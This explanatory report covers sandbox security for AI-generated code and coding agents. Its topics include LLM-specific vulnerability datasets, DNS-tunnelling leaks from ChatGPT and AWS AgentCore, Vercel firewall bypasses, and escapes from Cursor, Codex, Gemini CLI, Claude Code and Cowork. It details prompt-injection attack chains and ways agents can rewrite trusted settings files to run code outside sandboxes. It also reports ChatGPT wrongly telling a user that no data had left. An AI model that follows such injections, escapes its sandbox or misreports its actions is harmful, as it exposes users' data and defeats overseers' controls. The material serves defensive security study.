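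The two protected apps in the LLMSmith tests isolated generated code with Pyodide, a version of Python that runs inside a web browser. The code ran on the visitor's computer instead of the server, which removes the danger to the operator and other users. The drawbacks are a slow first visit, while the browser downloads Python, and a smaller choice of libraries. Companies such as e2b began to sell cloud sandboxes for model-written code, which avoid both drawbacks but make the app depend on another service.

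The flaw also kept appearing in new places, including Langroid, another of the eleven toolkits, which received CVE-2025-46725 in 2025. According to Ma and colleagues, an attacker could get Langroid's agent to place a malicious expression in a field that the software then passed to the eval function of pandas, a data-analysis library. This could give the attacker control of the host.

### Counting the flaws that need a model

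By 2026 several research groups had published large collections of vulnerabilities in AI software, the largest with 1,229 entries. Most of these vulnerabilities have little to do with language models. For example, a web page for managing models can have a faulty login like any other web page. Ma and colleagues found that attacks on only 11 of the 1,229 had to involve a model.

The LiLCVE dataset began with 2,888 vulnerabilities from 230 open-source AI components. Five researchers read the reports and worked out how each attack proceeded. They kept 116 as specific to software built around language models. The attack depended on something a model did in 41 of those, but not in the other 75.

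Of the 41 flaws, 20 involve running generated code or expressions, including the one in LLMMathChain. Seven involve generated database queries, seven involve agents misusing their tools, and seven arise when software displays or interprets a model's output unsafely. Just over half of the flaws are rated critical, a larger share than in the other datasets, though the paper's abstract and results section differ on how much larger.

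The count of forty-one is small and leaves out apps like MathGPT, which are each run by a single operator and rarely get a CVE. It is better evidence of which mistakes developers of open-source components make than of how many vulnerable systems exist.

Ma and colleagues define these as vulnerabilities that a model's actions trigger. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, attribute them more to the software around the model. In their view, a model usually gives an attacker a way to exploit an existing flaw, such as a database that runs every query it receives without checking it, rather than creating a new one. They built a test app whose agent could be manipulated into sending web requests from the server, and tried five attacks on it with seven models. Some models were much easier to manipulate than others.

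They left generated code out of their study, but the argument fits LLMMathChain well, because exec was dangerous long before GPT-3. The test results also mean that switching to a different model can make an app more or less vulnerable even if its code stays the same, whereas removing the old flaw protects the app with any model.

### How well AI agents repair them

Ma and colleagues also tested whether AI agents could repair the flaws. They combined five repair tools with four models and counted a repair as successful only if it stopped several variants of the attack and left the program's normal functions working.

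On average, the agents repaired 25.8% of the flaws that depend on a model, about 11 percentage points less than for the other 75 flaws. Differences in programming language, severity and date between the two groups may explain part of this gap. Adjusting for all three narrowed the gap but did not close it. The developers' patches for the model-dependent flaws were also longer, with a median of 43 changed lines, compared with 14 for the other flaws.

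The most common kind of failed repair kept the program working but left it open to some form of the attack. These repairs made up 27% to 44% of failures, depending on the tool. Another 11% to 25% stopped the attack but broke something users needed.

Results differed widely between models. Using the same repair tool (OpenHands), GPT-4o fixed three of the 41 flaws and the newer GPT-5.2-Codex fixed 22. Flaws involving generated code were among the easier ones to fix, probably because a call to exec or eval is easy to find. GPT-5.2-Codex repaired 15 of the 20 flaws in this category, but only two of the seven in which an agent misused its tools.

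## ChatGPT's code interpreter and other hosted sandboxes

MathGPT ran code written by its model on the same server that held its API key. OpenAI, Amazon and the web hosting company Vercel run model-written code in sandboxes on their own infrastructure. Most published flaws in these sandboxes concern what the code could send out.

### From a question to a result

Park tested ChatGPT's code interpreter in 2024 and found that ChatGPT creates a separate container for a conversation the first time it has to run code or store an uploaded file, such as a sales spreadsheet. The container ran Debian 12, a version of Linux.

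A small web server inside the container communicates with ChatGPT's other servers. It saves the spreadsheet in a folder for the conversation's files. The model then writes Python code that opens the file and adds up the sales. ChatGPT sends this code to the web server, which passes it to a Jupyter kernel, a program that runs Python in pieces and keeps the results in memory between them (it is unrelated to the operating system's kernel). The monthly totals come back by the same route, and the model uses them to write its answer. If the code also draws a chart, it saves the chart in the same folder, and the user can download it.

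When a user's session ends, ChatGPT resets the sandbox and stops any programs still running in it. But sessions can last several hours, so a hostile program could alter many uploaded documents before the reset.

Park inferred part of this design from the web server's functions. Check Point Research's later description, *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), is consistent with the design. In March 2026, ChatGPT still ran code in a Linux container, and attempts to connect directly from the container to the internet failed.

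The web server can also have flaws. In June 2024, Park uploaded an Excel file containing a link that caused an error in the Jupyter kernel. The web server mishandled the error, and the user saw only a general failure message. OpenAI fixed this in December 2024. Park warned that attackers might use such errors to crash the service or leak data, but demonstrated only the failed upload.

### What OpenAI pays researchers to find

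A customer can make ChatGPT's sandbox do things that would be alarming on most companies' servers. For instance, Park got a list of the programs running in the container through an ordinary conversation. OpenAI treats this as intended use in its bug bounty because the container holds only the customer's own files and gives the code no access beyond what the customer already has.

A researcher may mistake the inside of the container for one of OpenAI's servers, so the rules explain how to tell them apart. The rules, as Willison quoted them in November 2024, require anyone who claims to have run code outside the sandbox to include the system's description of its kernel. Inside the sandbox, that description gives a Linux version from 2016. gVisor, a user-space kernel, reports the same version to the programs it runs, which suggests that OpenAI was using it. Willison found the rules more useful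 than OpenAI's official documentation of the feature.

Vercel set similar terms for a bounty on its own Vercel Sandbox in August 2026. Vercel (2026) assumes that a customer's code is fully hostile and already controls everything inside its microVM. The code starts in a container within the microVM, but Vercel does not pay for container escapes that go no further than the microVM, because it treats the container as a convenience for developers.

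### Using up time, memory and disk space

Code can also use too much of the provider's processor time, memory or disk space. Providers therefore limit how long it can run, but they don't always publish the limit. In mid-2025, *Running in CIRCLE?* (Chua, 2025) found a documented limit of 30 seconds for Google's interpreter, but none in the documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral.

Chua, who works for Singapore's Government Technology Agency, built the CIRCLE benchmark to see whether models would write and run wasteful code on request. It contains 1,260 prompts. Sixty ask for heavy computation directly, and the other 1,200 pair each of 60 similar requests with 20 innocent-sounding reasons. Chua gave the prompts to four OpenAI models and three Google models, each with its provider's interpreter. GPT-4.1, one of the models tested, sorted the results into six categories. The table shows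 four of them, and the other two cover cases where the model offered a safer alternative or wrote code that did not do the job.

| Provider | Model | Refused | Asked for details | Ran the task | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6% | 14.7% | 16.4% | 28.3% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 4.0% | 10.5% | 20.3% | 53.0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 4.8% | 1.0% | 19.8% | 65.1% |
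| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.0% | 26.7% | 40.5% | 20.9% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.6% | 37.1% | 38.2% | 14.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 0.5% | 18.5% | 43.7% | 17.0% |
| OpenAI | o4-mini | 7.1% | 0.6% | 70.2% | 12.2% |

None of the models refused often. OpenAI's models completed at least 38% of the tasks and Google's at most about 20%, but Google's models ran out of time much more often, which Chua links to Google's 30-second limit. The difference between the two companies may therefore be due more to their sandboxes than to their models' caution. Chua treats a timeout as a sign of possible resource exhaustion, but it can equally mean that the limit worked.

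The tasks were fairly mild, and Chua kept them within the usual limits of hosted interpreters, which have one or two gigabytes of memory and no network connection. In one task, the model was credited with finding the largest table of numbers that would fit in about two gigabytes. Completing a task shows that a model will do heavy work when asked, but not that the work harmed the provider or anyone else. Chua reports no access to a host.

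The results for o4-mini, the model that refused most often, don't support Chua's conclusion that innocent-sounding reasons greatly weaken the models' defences. It refused 7.4% of the disguised requests and 7.1% of all requests, so it must have refused a smaller share of the direct ones.

There are other reasons for caution. Chua gives the time limit for the tests as five minutes in one place and three in another.

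According to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen prompt collections, Chua published no measure of agreement between raters. The seven models tested are from mid-2025 or earlier, and the results cover only two of the four providers that CIRCLE can test.

### Name lookups from ChatGPT's container

ChatGPT's container could not connect directly to the internet, but it could still make lookups in the Domain Name System (DNS), which programs use to find a website's numerical address. Other servers pass a lookup along until it reaches one chosen by the domain's owner, so an attacker who owns a domain can receive lookups from a sandbox that has no other way out. Using these lookups to carry data is called DNS tunnelling, and security researchers knew of it long before language models.

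Check Point Research showed that the tunnel could carry data from a conversation out of the container and an attacker's commands into it.

The attack worked only if the victim pasted a malicious prompt into ChatGPT. Check Point thought this quite plausible, because people often copy prompts from websites that promise better results or free access to paid features. After that, every new message in the conversation could leak. The attacker could choose to receive the user's words, text from uploaded files, or the model's summaries and conclusions, which may be more useful than a whole document.

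An attacker could also put the instructions into a GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT that other people can use. The victim then only had to open it and start typing. People who build GPTs are not supposed to see their users' conversations.

Check Point built a GPT that acted as a personal doctor. A test user uploaded laboratory results with the patient's name on them and described some symptoms. Check Point's server received the patient's identity and the model's medical assessment. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not.

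ChatGPT normally shows the user a permission request, including the destination, before a GPT sends data to an outside service. No request appeared here. According to Check Point, the model operated as if the container could not send anything out, so it did not treat the lookups as data transfers. A permission rule that relies on the model to recognise transfers will miss any route the model does not identify as one.

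The incoming commands gave the attacker a remote shell, a way to run commands on a distant computer. OpenAI lets customers run commands in their own containers, but the attacker was running them in the victim's. The results went straight to the attacker without appearing in the chat or passing through the model's safety checks. Only the network rule failed; the commands stayed inside the container, and Check Point reports no access to the host or to the data of anyone who had not used the prompt or the GPT.

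OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself. It finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, more than five weeks before Check Point published its findings. Check Point does not describe the fix or say how long OpenAI had known.

### AgentCore's sandbox mode

Amazon Web Services (AWS) had the same gap in Bedrock AgentCore, its service for building and running agents. The service's Code Interpreter runs each session in its own microVM and has three network settings. Public mode allows full internet access, and VPC mode connects the interpreter to a private network the customer controls. For Sandbox mode, AWS originally promised "complete isolation with no external access."

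On 1 September 2025, researchers at the security company BeyondTrust reported to AWS that code in Sandbox mode could still look up public domain names. They later used these lookups to run commands in the interpreter and get the results back. BeyondTrust (2026) notes that an attacker would first need to get code into the interpreter, for example through prompt injection or a compromised library. The interpreter comes with more than 270 third-party libraries.

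The damage then depends on the interpreter's role, the set of permissions that determines what it can use in the customer's AWS account. In BeyondTrust's demonstration, the role had access to stored files, and the researchers extracted invented customer records and passwords from their own test account. A default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read every file store in the account and had full access to its databases and stored secrets. Few programs that analyse a spreadsheet need such broad access. Least privilege, which means granting only the permissions a program needs, would have limited the loss even with the lookups allowed.

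AWS reproduced the problem within days and deployed a fix on 1 November, but then withdrew it "due to other factors". In December it told BeyondTrust that it would change the documentation instead. It gave the researcher a $100 gift card and rated the flaw's severity 7.5 out of 10.

AWS said publicly that the service was working as expected. Sandbox mode has to reach Amazon's S3 file storage, which requires name lookups, and customers who want complete isolation can choose VPC mode. The need to reach S3 explains why some lookups had to work, but not why code needed to look up domains unrelated to Amazon. AWS's statement also doesn't fit the original promise of complete isolation. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and AWS blocked the tunnel after all on 15 April.

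Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the same gap independently and reported it on 17 November 2025, the day AWS told BeyondTrust that it had withdrawn the first fix. Unit 42 warned that the word "sandbox" could add to the danger, because customers who trust the label may give the interpreter permissions they would never give a program with internet access.

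Unit 42 also found a weakness in the metadata service, which supplies each microVM with the credentials for its role. The service answered simple web requests without requiring a session token, a temporary code that makes such requests harder to forge. This mattered little in the Code Interpreter, where code is allowed to use the credentials anyway. It was more serious in AgentCore Runtime, which runs the agent's main program. If that program had a server-side request forgery flaw, a common web flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests for them, the outsider could have obtained the agent's credentials.

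AWS began requiring the token for newly deployed agents on 14 February 2026. The Code Interpreter accepts requests with or without it. Unit 42 also found that code could obtain an upload address for AWS's internal log storage. AWS called this expected behaviour because the address works for only one location.

As with ChatGPT, the network rule failed but the barrier around the code held. Neither team reported reaching the host or another customer's account. BeyondTrust praised AWS for using microVMs, which it considered stronger isolation than some competitors offer.

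### Approved servers and Vercel's firewall

Vercel Sandbox has a firewall intended to close this gap. It runs on the host, where code inside the microVM cannot change it, and checks both connections and name lookups against the customer's rules. It can also add a password or key to a request after the request leaves the microVM, so the code can use the credential without having it.

Vercel customers can give the sandbox firewall an allowlist of domains. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* explains that the firewall reads the requested site's name at the start of an encrypted connection and checks it against the list. The firewall normally lets approved connections through without decrypting them. Vercel's documentation, *Sandbox firewall*, calls it "a critical tool to prevent data exfiltration", the theft of data by sending it out.

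In October 2026 the security start-up AIR found a way to leak data past the allowlist. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that the leak used the checks that servers make on digital certificates, the files that prove a computer's identity online. Code in the sandbox contacted only an approved server, but when that server checked a certificate, it contacted the attacker and passed on the data.

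The firewall had applied its rules correctly. An allowlist controls which servers the sandbox can contact, but not which servers those contact in turn. Niv Hoffman, AIR's co-founder, called the leak "very hard" to patch for this reason. A shorter allowlist leaves fewer servers that could pass data on, but a single server that makes this kind of check may be enough for a leak.

According to Hoffman, Vercel said it needed time and did not yet know how it would fix the problem. Vercel did not immediately answer Smalley's request for comment, so its position is known only through AIR, which sells AI security. AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, though Hoffman could not rule it out. Again, only the network rule failed, and the code did not reach the host.

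### PwnEscape and the host's memory

Vercel's bounty ran from 18 August to 1 September 2026 and offered up to $1 million in total for escapes through either the microVM or the firewall. The largest reward, $50,000, was for reading or changing another customer's data. Before the contest, Vercel's chief technology officer had tested the sandbox using an AI model without safeguards. The model did not escape, but it studied the microVM's kernel and built a copy of the system for testing.

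One contestant, Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai, found a flaw in the Linux kernel's networking code that let a program in a microVM read the host's memory, about 32 bytes at a time. According to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), Vercel confirmed that this worked on its live sandboxes. Yibelo also crashed a host and took full control of one, but only on pwn.ai's own machines, set up to match Vercel's. His team directed the research and used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reasoning.

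The bug was in the host's kernel. Each microVM has a separate kernel, but its network traffic still passes through the host's. The microVM itself had no flaw, and pwn.ai found no mistake in Vercel's settings. Vercel warned that other large cloud companies rely on the same part of Linux to keep their customers apart.

The flaw, nicknamed PwnEscape, is listed as CVE-2026-99999. The kernel's maintainers rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, although an attacker must already be running code in a virtual machine on the host. That requirement does little to protect a company that sells sandboxes, because any customer can do that. Vercel said that none of the contest's reports showed anyone reading a customer's files, secrets or application data. The Hacker News found no reports of real attacks.

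Michael S. Tsirkin of the software company Red Hat wrote the fix, which adds a check at five places in the kernel's networking code. Tsirkin described it as "a defence in depth measure", an extra barrier that does not replace a fuller check when traffic enters the kernel.

Data can also pass between customers who use the same disk one after another. In September 2026, Cloudflare (2026), another hosting company, disclosed that a flaw in its Containers service could expose data that earlier customers' programs had left on disk. Researchers at Accomplish found the flaw, and Cloudflare has fixed it.

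## Coding agents on a developer's own computer

Auto-GPT was a program that people ran on their own computers in 2023. The user typed a goal, and GPT-4 broke it into steps and chose a command for each, such as opening a website, writing a file or running Python code. LLMSmith found no vulnerability in Auto-GPT, which ran its Python code in containers. However, Positive Security's *Hacking Auto-GPT and escaping its docker container* (2023) described how text on a web page could make Auto-GPT run an attacker's code, and how that code could then escape the container.

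The attack was an indirect prompt injection, hidden in a web page that the user had asked Auto-GPT to summarise. GPT-4 chose its next step from a summary of the page, and at first the summary garbled the instructions. After about a day of rewording, the researchers had a version that worked more than 90% of the time.

When the attacker's code used eval to run a downloaded script, GPT-4 sometimes rewrote it to print the script instead. It never made this change to code that did the same thing without eval. Positive Security concluded that the model had learned to avoid eval from the many warnings in its training data, without any deeper understanding of the danger.

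Positive Security found two ways to reach the host, and both needed the user to restart Auto-GPT. One affected people who built the container from the project's source code instead of following the official instructions. Their container could write to the file that set how Docker started it. Hostile code could change that file and gain control of the host the next time the container started.

The other flaw affected people who ran Auto-GPT itself without Docker. Their setup was safer in one respect, because the model's Python ran in a separate container that did not hold the OpenAI key. However, a command added in version 0.4.1 allowed path traversal, so a specially written file name could lead outside the permitted folder. An attacker could use this to overwrite Auto-GPT's own program files.

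Version 0.4.3 closed both routes (CVE-2023-37273 and CVE-2023-37274) on 28 June 2023, two weeks after Positive Security's first report. It also fixed a flaw that might have let an attacker fake Auto-GPT's on-screen messages. An optional filter for shell commands remained easy to bypass. Prompt injection also remained possible, because Auto-GPT works by letting the result of each command influence the next.

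In both escapes, the attacker changed a file without breaking the container, and a program outside the container trusted that file the next time the program started. In 2026, researchers found the same problem in coding agents from several large companies.

### What a coding agent can reach

A hosted code interpreter usually holds only the files a customer has uploaded. An agent on a developer's computer runs alongside source code, cloud credentials, logged-in browser sessions and SSH keys for other machines. The developer may also have permission to publish software packages that other people install. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) point out in Pillar Security's series *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* that the same agent routinely reads text by strangers, including documentation, bug reports and comments in other people's code.

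In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tried to exploit this access in an internal exercise by emailing a colleague a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Because the user had supplied the request, the model's defences had no suspicious third-party text to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network traffic would have stopped the theft.

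### How the products confine commands

Claude Code has a sandbox, but it is off until the user turns it on. When it is on, Anthropic's documentation says, the operating system lets shell commands write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any others the user adds. Claude Code normally asks the user before a command contacts a new domain. Anthropic built the sandbox partly because users approved most permission requests without much attention, and it reduced those requests by 84%.

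The default rules for reading are much looser. According to Anthropic's documentation in May 2026, sandboxed commands could read almost the whole computer unless the user blocked particular folders. A hostile command could therefore read a credentials file, and the network rule had to stop it from sending the contents out.

Much of Claude Code runs outside this sandbox. Its own tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules. Tool servers on the user's computer and hooks have the user's full access. Hooks are commands listed in a settings file that Claude Code runs at certain moments, such as the start of a session. If a command fails in the sandbox, the model may request to run it again outside. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. Users can turn off these last two behaviors.

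Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox program for anyone who lets Claude Code work without asking permission. Each encloses the whole agent, including its file tools and hooks.

Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line, has stricter defaults. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands have no network access and can write only to the project folder and temporary folders. Codex asks before it goes beyond those limits. Its web search tool normally uses OpenAI's own index of results rather than live pages. This gives an attacker fewer chances to plant text but does not make the results trustworthy.

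Codex users can loosen or tighten these rules. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes named profiles that combine file and network rules, such as one that lets Codex inspect a project without changing it. Users can also name commands that may run outside the sandbox, which OpenAI suggests as an alternative to widening access for everything. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the company lets its own staff's Codex contact expected destinations but requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

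Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. The official description of one of its flaws, in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50548*, states that Cursor sandboxed the agent's commands by default and let each command write to its working folder. Commands in the sandbox ran without the user's approval.

Google's Gemini CLI asks the user to approve every action and offers an optional sandbox. According to *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind*, by Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, turning on the sandbox starts a container with Docker or a similar program and gives it access to the project folder.

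### Files that other programs trust

All four products let the agent write to the project folder, because an agent that cannot change the code is of little use to a programmer. But the folder also holds settings that control how the developer's tools build, test and start the project, and some of those settings specify a command to run.

A code editor reads such files all the time. It looks for the project's copy of Python, uses Git (the standard tool for tracking changes to code) to check which files have changed, and loads lists of tasks. Running the files automatically was convenient when a colleague wrote them, but a prompt injection can make an agent write them too, without the agent writing anywhere it isn't allowed to. The editor then runs the attacker's code outside the sandbox with the user's full access.

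Pillar found and reproduced seven escapes in Cursor, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, Google's agent-based code editor. All of them affected the developer's own computer.

| Tool | What failed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Its Python extension ran an interpreter that the agent had altered | Fixed |
| Cursor | Its Git extension acted on Git settings kept under an unexpected folder name | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
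| Cursor | It ran commands from a hook file in the project | Fixed in 3.0.0 (CVE-2026-48124) |
| Antigravity | The editor ran a task file that the agent had written | Accepted as valid but downgraded |
| Codex CLI | A list of safe commands checked only each command's name | Fixed in 0.95.0, with a bounty for a high-severity flaw |
| Codex CLI, Cursor, Gemini CLI | The agent could give instructions to Docker, which ran outside the sandbox | Fixed |
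| Antigravity | Its macOS sandbox allowed everything that it did not specifically forbid | Accepted as valid but downgraded |

Cohen and colleagues say that in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted program would later use. This slightly overstates the pattern, since only the first four rows clearly fit it.

The other three are older kinds of mistake. Antigravity's macOS sandbox relied on a blocklist, like the protections in pysandbox, and the list omitted some features of the operating system. Codex treated a Git command as safe because it normally only displays information, but certain options make it do more. Docker runs as a background service with wide access to the computer, so an agent that can send it requests can use it to do things the sandbox forbids. Anthropic had warned Claude Code users in its documentation in May 2026 that opening Docker's control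 channel to the sandbox would effectively give commands access to the host.

Google downgraded both flaws because it considered them difficult to exploit, since an attacker would have to trick the developer or get them to trust a repository (a shared project folder) that contained an injection. Pillar replied that trusting a poisoned repository is exactly the everyday risk these agents introduce, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Pillar's argument seems stronger, because developers constantly download strangers' projects and a sandbox is supposed to protect them when one is hostile. Pillar's summary lists no fix for either Antigravity flaw.

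Pillar sells software that watches for files passing from an agent to a trusted program, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. But the vendors fixed five of the seven flaws, which suggests they also took the flaws seriously. The problem also extends beyond the tools Pillar tested. *Bad Vibes*, a conference talk by Ashkenazi and Tsukerman (2026) of Palo Alto Networks, described breaking coding agents 70 times with the same few kinds of bug, including sandbox escapes.

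A vendor can fix one of these flaws by making a particular file read-only or by asking the user before the editor runs it. Fixing them all this way requires knowing every file that any program on the computer might treat as code, and a new editor extension can add another. As a more general remedy, Cohen and colleagues recommend running the helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent wherever possible. They also want tools to record whether a person, a downloaded project or an agent created each file, so that an editor could require more than a file's presence in the folder before running it.

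### Settings that control the agent itself

The agent is also a trusted program that reads files from the project. Each time it starts, it loads settings that control which commands need approval, whether the sandbox is on and which hooks to run. If sandboxed code can change those settings, that code can control what the agent does the next time it starts.

Kalendarov and colleagues at the security company Cymulate found this problem in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI, and published their findings on 7 April 2026. In each case they assumed that an attacker had already taken control inside the sandbox, for instance through prompt injection, and asked whether the sandbox would protect the host.

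Claude Code's Linux sandbox made the project's settings file read-only, but only if the file existed when the sandbox started. Most projects don't have this file, so sandboxed code could create it and add a hook that Claude Code would run on the host the next time the user opened the project. This flaw, CVE-2026-25725, had a severity score of 7.7. Anthropic received the report on 5 January 2026, fixed the flaw in version 2.1.2 on 21 January and paid the researchers a bounty.

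Gemini CLI's version was broader because its container could change the user's main settings, which apply to every project. An attacker who got into one project could run code on the host when the user next started Gemini anywhere. The container also held the user's Google login token, which an attacker could steal and use from another computer without escaping the container. The token might give access to the victim's Google Cloud projects as well as their Gemini account.

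On Windows, Gemini CLI also looked in the project folder for the program that starts its sandbox container. A hostile project could include a fake program of the same name, which would run on the host before the sandbox existed. This attack worked only if the user had turned the sandbox on. Kalendarov and colleagues reported the Gemini flaws to Google on 7 January. Google acknowledged the report, but when they published 90 days later, it had neither released a fix nor told them whether it accepted the findings.

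The dispute with OpenAI was about Codex's settings folder. Kalendarov and colleagues found that if the folder did not exist, Codex's file-editing tool could create it without asking the user. The new settings could turn off the sandbox the next time Codex started. They could also leave the sandbox on and set a command to run after each of the agent's turns, using a feature intended for things like desktop notifications. That command runs outside the sandbox, even though a user who checked the settings would still see the sandbox switched on.

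OpenAI closed the report on 24 February 2026 as "informational". It said that prompt injection was out of scope for its bounty and that changing the settings file required the user's approval. The researchers replied the same day that prompt injection was only the means of delivery. They argued that the flaw was that code inside the sandbox could change the sandbox's rules. Their video showed no approval request when the folder was missing. OpenAI did not answer, and the platform that handles its bounties confirmed the closure in March.

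OpenAI's documentation in June 2026 suggests that the researchers had found a real gap. According to the documentation, the settings folder is read-only "when it exists as a directory", while Git's folder is protected whether it appears as a folder or a file. OpenAI's two reasons had not addressed this condition on the settings folder. Codex may have other checks, so this does not prove that the attack still worked in June.

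OpenAI's scope rule makes sense for reports that only show a model following bad instructions, because no company can yet fully prevent that, but less sense for reports about a sandbox, which is meant to limit the damage after the model has followed them.

It is hard to protect a file that does not exist yet. Anthropic's separate sandbox program has a similar limitation on Linux, because it lists the files to protect only once, at launch, and does not cover any that the session creates later. Anthropic warns that a session with write access to the wrong settings could leave behind hooks that run outside the sandbox on the next start, and advises users to review what an unattended session has created.

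Attackers can also put a settings file into a project without going through the agent. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code acting on a project's contents before it asked the user whether to trust the folder. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a colleague's changes for review, and a hook ran as soon as the developer opened them. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads the project's settings.

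### DuneSlide

Two flaws in Cursor, which Cato AI Labs named DuneSlide, let the agent write files that the sandbox should have kept out of reach, rather than misuse files it was allowed to change. Ravia (2026) explains in *DuneSlide* that an attack through either flaw began with an ordinary request from the user. To answer it, the agent read a web search result or data from a connected service that contained a prompt injection.

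One of them, CVE-2026-50548, let the model add to the folders its commands could write to. Cursor allowed each command to write to its working folder, normally the project. But the model could choose a different working folder, and Cursor added that folder to the permitted list without checking whether it was part of the project.

CVE-2026-50549 involved symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. Cursor followed each link to check whether its destination was inside the project. If it could not work out the destination, it checked the link's own location instead, which was always inside the project. A safer check would have blocked writes to any link it could not follow.

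Either flaw let an attacker replace the program that enforced Cursor's sandbox, and later commands then ran on the host with the user's access. Both flaws scored 9.8, well above the 7.7 for the Claude Code flaw, although all three could give an attacker the same control of the computer. The starting points probably explain most of the difference, since the Claude Code score assumes that the attacker already has code running in the sandbox, while the Cursor attacks start from text on the internet.

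Cursor received the reports on 19 February 2026 and rejected them four days later. It said its threat model, the list of attacks it tries to defend against, did not cover misuse of tool servers, even standard, harmless ones. This reason was weak, because the same text could also arrive through a web search. Ravia's team took the matter to Cursor's security staff, arguing that the flaws were severe, and the staff reopened both reports. Cursor fixed both flaws in version 3.0, released on 2 April.

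### Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. Its users often cannot judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic relied less on their approval and ran the agent's code in a virtual machine on their computer. According to Anthropic, the virtual machine could access a folder chosen by the user and Claude's own settings folder, but "nothing else on the host is visible".

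On 23 July 2026, the security company Accomplish AI published an escape called SharedRoot that contradicted this. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* explains that on Macs, the virtual machine had a writable connection to the host's whole file system. Only the virtual machine's root account was supposed to have access to it. The agent normally ran under an account with few rights, but a flaw in the Linux kernel (CVE-2026-46331) let it become root.

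In Accomplish's test, a researcher connected one folder, sent a short message and watched the agent read and write files all over the Mac without a permission request. The agent could access SSH keys and cloud credentials. Accomplish estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had been exposed.

The kernel flaw, which had a severity score of nearly eight out of ten, gave the agent root access inside the virtual machine. It did not by itself break the barrier between the virtual machine and the Mac, but the virtual machine was already connected to every file the user could open. If Anthropic had connected only the chosen folder, root access would have given the agent little additional access to the Mac.

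Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without directly fixing the escape. The Next Web gives no reason for the decision. The next version of Cowork ran tasks in the cloud by default, which avoided the problem for most people, but anyone who still ran it locally had to tighten the settings themselves. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* describes the change as a partial mitigation.

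Anthropic had a stronger case for rejecting an earlier report about Cowork on Windows. The security company Armadin found that it could run commands as root inside the virtual machine and switch off its network restrictions. The Windows service that manages the virtual machine accepted requests from any program that appeared to be Anthropic's, and passed along some of the settings in those requests without checking them. According to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026), Anthropic replied that the attacker must already be able to run code on the user's computer.

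Armadin's attack goes from the host into the virtual machine, whereas SharedRoot goes from the virtual machine to the host. Someone who can already run programs as the user can read that user's files without involving Cowork. But Armadin answered that a virtual machine on an office worker's computer gives intruders somewhere to hide, because security software struggles to see inside it. Anthropic concedes that point in its description of Cowork. It offers companies activity logs to examine afterwards, but says these are not the same as live monitoring.

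Another flaw in Cowork leaked files without an escape from the virtual machine. The machine could contact only approved domains, which had to include Anthropic's own service. Outside researchers put hidden instructions in a file, together with a key to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. As in the leak from Vercel's sandbox, the firewall allowed the upload because the destination was approved. Anthropic fixed this by adding a check that accepts only requests carrying the key issued to that virtual machine.

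Since 6 October 2026, new Cowork tasks on Anthropic's individual plans have run in temporary environments on the company's servers, while older tasks continue on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* says these environments cannot reach the user's home or office network and can open only the local folders the user has connected. But any local file Claude opens is processed on Anthropic's servers.

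The move protects the computer from code that Claude runs, but Claude can still act through whatever the user has connected, such as email or a browser. Users can also let Claude click and type directly in applications they approve. That feature has no sandbox, and Claude can use those applications to open, change or delete files outside the connected folders.

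## Tool servers and the Model Context Protocol

Agents increasingly query databases and book meetings through tool servers, separate programs that offer agents a set of actions and carry them out on request. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for the messages between agents and these servers. A company can write one server for its calendar, and any agent that follows the standard can then use it.

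Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic donated it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, and that OpenAI, Google and most major AI coding tools have adopted it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that by July 2026 developers were downloading MCP's software libraries more than 400 million times a month.

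A local server runs on the user's computer. The agent's application starts it and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output (stdio). A remote server runs elsewhere and receives requests over the web. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP's designers originally had a single application and a local server in mind. Logins matter little between two programs on one person's computer, but they matter more for a remote server, which may receive requests from anyone on the internet.

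### A weather request

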